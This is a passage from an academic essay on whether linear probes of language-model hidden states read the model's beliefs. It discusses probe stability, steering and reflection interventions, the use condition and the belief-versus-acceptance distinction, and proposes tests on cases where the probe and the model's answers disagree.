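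Context also makes it unclear which belief a probe is reading. When a prompt calls a premise incorrect, the model may accept that or rely on its own view of the premise. Schouten and colleagues found that, in its later layers, instruction-tuned OLMo was more likely than the untuned model to represent the prompt's claims as true. A probe may then be reading what the model judges to follow if the text is right, which may differ from what the model would conclude by itself.

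Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025) also studied stability, in *Representational and Behavioral Stability of Truth in Large Language Models*. They used sixteen open models and statements about cities, medicines and word meanings. Besides true and false statements, they included invented ones, such as "Dostab is a scencer", and statements from well-known fiction, such as "Snozzberry is a type of berry". They trained probes to separate true statements from all the others, then retrained them with the invented or fictional statements treated as true. They counted how many true statements the original probe labelled true and the retrained probe did not. In a parallel test, they gave the models 100 of the same statements as beliefs to hold, then asked about the true statements again.

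| Share of true statements that lost the label "true" | Cities | Medicines | Word meanings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe, invented statements counted as true | 2.1% | 4.5% | 32.7% |
| Probe, fictional statements counted as true | 0.4% | 0.6% | 4.1% |
| Model's answers, invented statements in the prompt | 36.3% | 27.1% | 21.4% |
| Model's answers, fictional statements in the prompt | 26.1% | 24.6% | 18.4% |

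Dies and colleagues describe these losses as retractions of belief and conclude that unfamiliar content destabilizes a model's beliefs more than familiar fiction does. That description is reasonable for the lower half of the table, although a model that has just read a hundred made-up statements may be going along with the prompt. It does not fit the upper half, where the probe was retrained on different labels but the language model and its hidden states were unchanged, so no belief changed. On word meanings, the original probes had classified about 70% of the true statements as true, and relabelling the invented words reversed nearly half of those classifications. The probe's output there depended heavily on how the researchers had classified a separate group of statements.

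The probe results for cities are also less striking next to a control. When the researchers counted random vectors as true, 1.8% of the true statements lost their label, almost as many as with invented cities. The subjects' order of stability was also reversed between the probes and the models' answers, with cities the most stable for the probes and the least stable for the answers. Part of the reason is that only statements already labeled "true" can lose that label, and the models' answers had called only about 61% of the true city statements true, compared with about 94% for the probes.

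### What it means for a model to use a representation

A probe can make the same errors as a model by reading something that accompanies the model's beliefs but is not itself a belief. Herrmann and Levinstein exclude such cases with the use condition, which requires a belief to help guide what the model does. In *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, Friedman and Duede (2026) restate this as a requirement that the representation be "typically deployed in helping generate system output". "Typically" matters because researchers can often make a model respond to a signal that it usually ignores.

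The standard experiment adds a multiple of the probe's direction v to a hidden state h while the model is running:

h′ = h + αv

where α sets the size of the push. If the model uses the direction to represent truth, pushing a false statement towards "true" should make the model treat it as true.

In 2023, Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark ran an influential experiment of this kind with simple, uncontroversial statements. According to Schouten and colleagues, they moved the model's representations along the directions that several kinds of probe had found and measured how much more likely the model became to call a false statement true. The most effective direction was the difference between the average representations of true and false statements. Friedman and Duede cite the study as evidence that large enough models represent truth along a clear linear direction.

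Schouten and colleagues then tested whether shifting the model's internal state for one statement changes the probe's reading of related statements. In layers 8 to 14 of the larger Llama-2 model, they shifted the states of premises that the prompt had called correct towards "false". The probe's reading fell by at most about ten percentage points for answers that those premises supported, and rose for answers they contradicted. If the shift had just leaked from one sentence to the next, both kinds of answer would have looked more false. The opposite movements suggest that the model worked out the consequences of treating the premise as false. But the researchers measured those consequences along the same direction they had used to shift the premises, so the experiment shows that one reading influences another but doesn't show that either influences what the model says.

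Mallen and colleagues measured the output itself. Instead of a push of fixed size, they used a reflection:

h′ = h − 2⟨h − μ, w⟩w

where μ is the average hidden state, w is the probe's direction scaled to length 1, and ⟨h − μ, w⟩ is how far the state lies from the average along that direction. A state three units above average ends up three units below it. This avoids pushing a state further along the direction than ordinary states go. They applied the reflection in Bob's prompts and checked how well the models still gave Bob's answers.

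With every kind of probe, reflections in the early layers often made the output random. The researchers suspect that these reflections moved the states outside the range the later layers can handle. Reflections had relatively small effects in the middle layers, where the probes had been best at reading the correct answer regardless of the name in the prompt. The effects would probably be larger if the models relied heavily on the truth signal there to work out Bob's answers, so the signal can be present in those prompts without much affecting the output.

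### Accurate probes and influential directions

Both studies found that the direction from logistic regression had less influence over the model than the difference between averages. Mallen and colleagues report that the gap was large, although the averages were relatively inaccurate on prompts like those in training. In the smaller Llama model that Schouten and colleagues tested, logistic regression was 96% accurate and the averages 89%, but in their pushing experiment on the larger model, logistic regression had the smaller effect. So the most accurate probe does not necessarily find the direction that most affects the model, and a researcher who chooses probes by accuracy may be choosing those whose answers come partly from the probe's own training rather than from the model.

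If adding a logistic regression probe's weights to a hidden state has only a small effect, that does not prove that the model does not use the information the probe reads. Logistic regression finds weights that separate a signal from noise, and adding them to the hidden state may not strengthen the signal in the form the model stores.

The difference between averages has the opposite problem. Mallen and colleagues cite a proof by one of them, Nora Belrose, that this direction has a positive inner product with every linear direction that separates the two classes. Pushing along it therefore raises the score of every such probe. If true statements contain more familiar pairs of names on average, the push also makes the names in a statement look like a more familiar pair. The model may then call a false statement true because of that familiarity, even if the model has no separate representation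 of truth.

The most direct test of the whole set of conditions comes from Mendozza and Søgaard (2026), in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*. They trained linear probes on the hidden states and on single attention heads, and judged the results by the four conditions that Herrmann and Levinstein had proposed:

| Condition | Finding |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | strong in large models |
| Use | pushing states along the probe's direction reliably changes behaviour |
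| Coherence | moderate across models |
| Uniformity | training on varied data gives directions that are consistent across subjects |

The results were particularly encouraging for single heads. Mendozza and Søgaard conclude that the results support the view that language models can have attitudes such as belief under some standard philosophical accounts. One such account is minimal functionalism, which defines mental states by the role they play in a system.

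This is good evidence that something in large models behaves like belief, but weaker evidence about the surplus. A probe that is more accurate than the model's beliefs can still pass the accuracy condition, and training on varied data may produce uniformity by combining separate signals. Moderate coherence could mean that the model's beliefs are inconsistent or that the probe reads them imperfectly. Only the use condition requires changing something in the model, and its result describes what happens in general, while the surplus consists of exceptions.

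Steering does not always work, either. *On Reasoning Correctness Directions* (2026) steered a model's attention heads along directions associated with correct reasoning and compared results on 256 test problems with and without steering. Steering helped inconsistently across several ways of finding the direction and choosing heads. When the number of heads was varied, no setting corrected more than 5 of the 256 final answers. Steering all 22 available heads along the probe's directions corrected 3 answers and made 7 correct ones wrong. Heads chosen for how well they separated correct from incorrect reasoning were no more consistently useful than heads chosen at random.

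This result contrasts with the gains that Li, Patel and colleagues obtained with a fixed shift on questions about misconceptions, but it doesn't show that the model ignores the directions. If a direction represents the belief that a step of reasoning is correct, pushing along it should make the model more confident in the step, but there is no reason it should make the step better. To test whether the model uses the direction, researchers have to measure what the belief would affect, such as whether the model goes back to check its work.

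### What a successful push leaves open

A push along v can change the output through a part of the network that is inactive on ordinary statements. Suppose a unit in a later layer outputs max(0, v·h − 10), and v·h lies between −3 and 3 for every statement the model normally reads. The unit then always outputs zero, so v does not affect any answer through it. If a push adds 12 to v·h, the unit becomes active whenever the original value was above −2 and may change the answer. Such a change would be caused by the push and would not show that v affects the model's answers to ordinary statements.

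Reflections reduce this risk because they keep each state about as far from the average along that direction as it was before. Pushes of the same size in random directions also help, since they show how much disturbance alone changes the output. Another useful test is to remove the signal by setting each state's component along v to the average. This should make the answers worse if the model normally relies on the direction, and should do nothing if the direction affects the output only when pushed hard.

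A model may use a direction on most statements but not on those that give the probe its extra accuracy. In the earlier example of 1,000 statements, the probe and the answers agree on 690 and disagree on 310, and the extra accuracy comes entirely from the disagreements. Suppose a push along the direction changes 60% of the model's answers. All 600 of those could be among the 690 agreements, leaving the answers to the other 310 statements unchanged.

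There is reason to expect a difference, because on the 230 statements where only the probe was right, the hidden state carried the signal the probe reads as the correct verdict, yet the model gave the opposite answer. The model either did not use the signal or gave more weight to something else. An average over all 1,000 statements does not distinguish these two cases.

### Intervening only where probe and answers disagree

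The missing test would separately examine the statements on which the probe and the model disagree. Suppose a true statement has a margin of −1, so the model wrongly answers NO. If the signal that the probe reads contributes +2 to the margin and everything else contributes −3, removing the signal lowers the margin to −3. If the model doesn't use the signal on this statement, the margin stays at −1. The answer remains NO in both cases, so the researcher has to measure the margin, because counting changed answers would miss the difference.

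The test could go like this:

1. Train the probe on one set of statements and find the disagreements in another.
2. Use a second probe, trained on different data, to confirm them, since choosing the cases where a noisy probe disagrees also selects many of its errors.
3. Remove the signal from each disagreement and measure the change in the margin.
4. Do the same for statements where probe and answers agree and the signal is equally strong, and repeat everything with random directions.

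If an experiment finds a clear effect on questions where the probe and the model agree but none where they disagree, that would be strong evidence against reading the probe's extra accuracy as unexpressed belief. The disagreements are the cases that matter, and there the probe would be using information that the model does not use.

Equal effects would be harder to interpret. They would show that the model took the signal into account but that something outweighed it. If that was a habit of saying NO, or a trained tendency to agree with the user, the model plausibly believed what the probe found and did not say so. If it was other evidence about the statement, the model may have weighed both sides and reached the wrong conclusion, without secretly believing what the probe found.

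Mallen and colleagues come close to this test, because Bob's prompts contain many statements where the probe and the model's output disagree by design. But the researchers know why the model's output departs from the truth, since they trained the model to follow Bob's rule. In an ordinary model, they would have to find out why.

Sample size is another obstacle. In the logic task described earlier, the 4-billion-parameter model produced only 52 trials on which the probe was right and the answer wrong. If half of them responded to the intervention, the 95% interval would run from about 36% to 64%. A convincing test would need several hundred such trials, and so a much larger or harder set of questions.

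### Whether behaviour has to settle it

Friedman and Duede argue that studying a model's internals isn't enough to show that a state is a belief rather than something similar. They say researchers also need to see how the system behaves in many different settings. Their main example of a similar state is acceptance, as described by the philosopher Michael Bratman. A person who accepts a claim treats it as good enough to act on, whether or not they believe it. A defence lawyer, for instance, may act throughout a trial as if her client were innocent without ever believing it.

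A claim that a model accepts without believing could still meet most of the conditions for belief, because it would influence the model's output, could appear in many subjects and would be fairly consistent with other accepted claims. Friedman and Duede note that philosophers distinguish belief from acceptance by how each changes. Belief responds to evidence and stays the same across contexts, whereas acceptance depends on what is at stake. Friedman and Duede doubt that a probe trained on true and false statements can detect this difference.

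They compare the problem with research on electric fish, which find objects in the dark by sensing distortions in their own electric fields. Biologists first tested the fish with signals that covered the whole body. After watching the fish hunt, they tried the narrow signals that prey produce and found a filtering mechanism they had missed. On this view, researchers can learn from a system's behaviour what to look for inside it.

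Slocum and colleagues' results fit the argument well, and also suggest an answer to it. Models given a claim in a prompt used it in their work but dropped it when challenged, as one would expect from acceptance. Models trained on documents kept the claim when challenged. Linear probes distinguished the prompted claims from genuine knowledge, so such methods can sometimes tell the two states apart. But without the behavioural tests, the probes would have shown only that the two groups of hidden states differed.

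Friedman and Duede also mention a theory that a person's beliefs are fragmented, with different situations bringing out different ones. The model that used the inverse cube law in physics problems but rejected it in a critique seems to fit this theory. If so, the model may have no single belief about gravity for the probe to match, and we would have to specify a situation before asking whether the probe reads the model's belief.

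Someone who thinks that probes find unexpressed knowledge can accept that a belief has to show in behaviour but deny that it has to show in the answer to a direct question, as long as it shows under other conditions. The quirky models are an example. Their outputs on Bob's prompts never reveal the correct sum, but they give it when the prompt names Alice, and a probe trained on Alice's prompts is mostly right on Bob's. For an ordinary model, researchers would have to find conditions that bring out the correct answer as Alice's name does.

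Researchers could start by testing the consequences of statements on which the probe and the model disagree. Suppose a model answers that a town is not in Switzerland, but the probe indicates that it is. The researcher can ask, in a separate conversation, which currency a visitor to the town should bring. If the model recommends Swiss francs, and removing the signal the probe reads changes that advice, then the model is using the claim it denied. If it recommends euros, its behaviour agrees with its answer, and the simplest explanation is that it is wrong about the town.

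The new conditions must not supply the answer. A long chain of reasoning might lead the model to a judgement it didn't already hold, and a question about Swiss currency might suggest that the town is in Switzerland. Asking short questions about several consequences, and asking the same questions about towns the model places correctly, would reduce both risks. If the model's behaviour still never followed the probe on the disputed statements under any conditions, the probe's verdicts on them would fail the use condition, and there would be no reason left to attribute those verdicts to the model.
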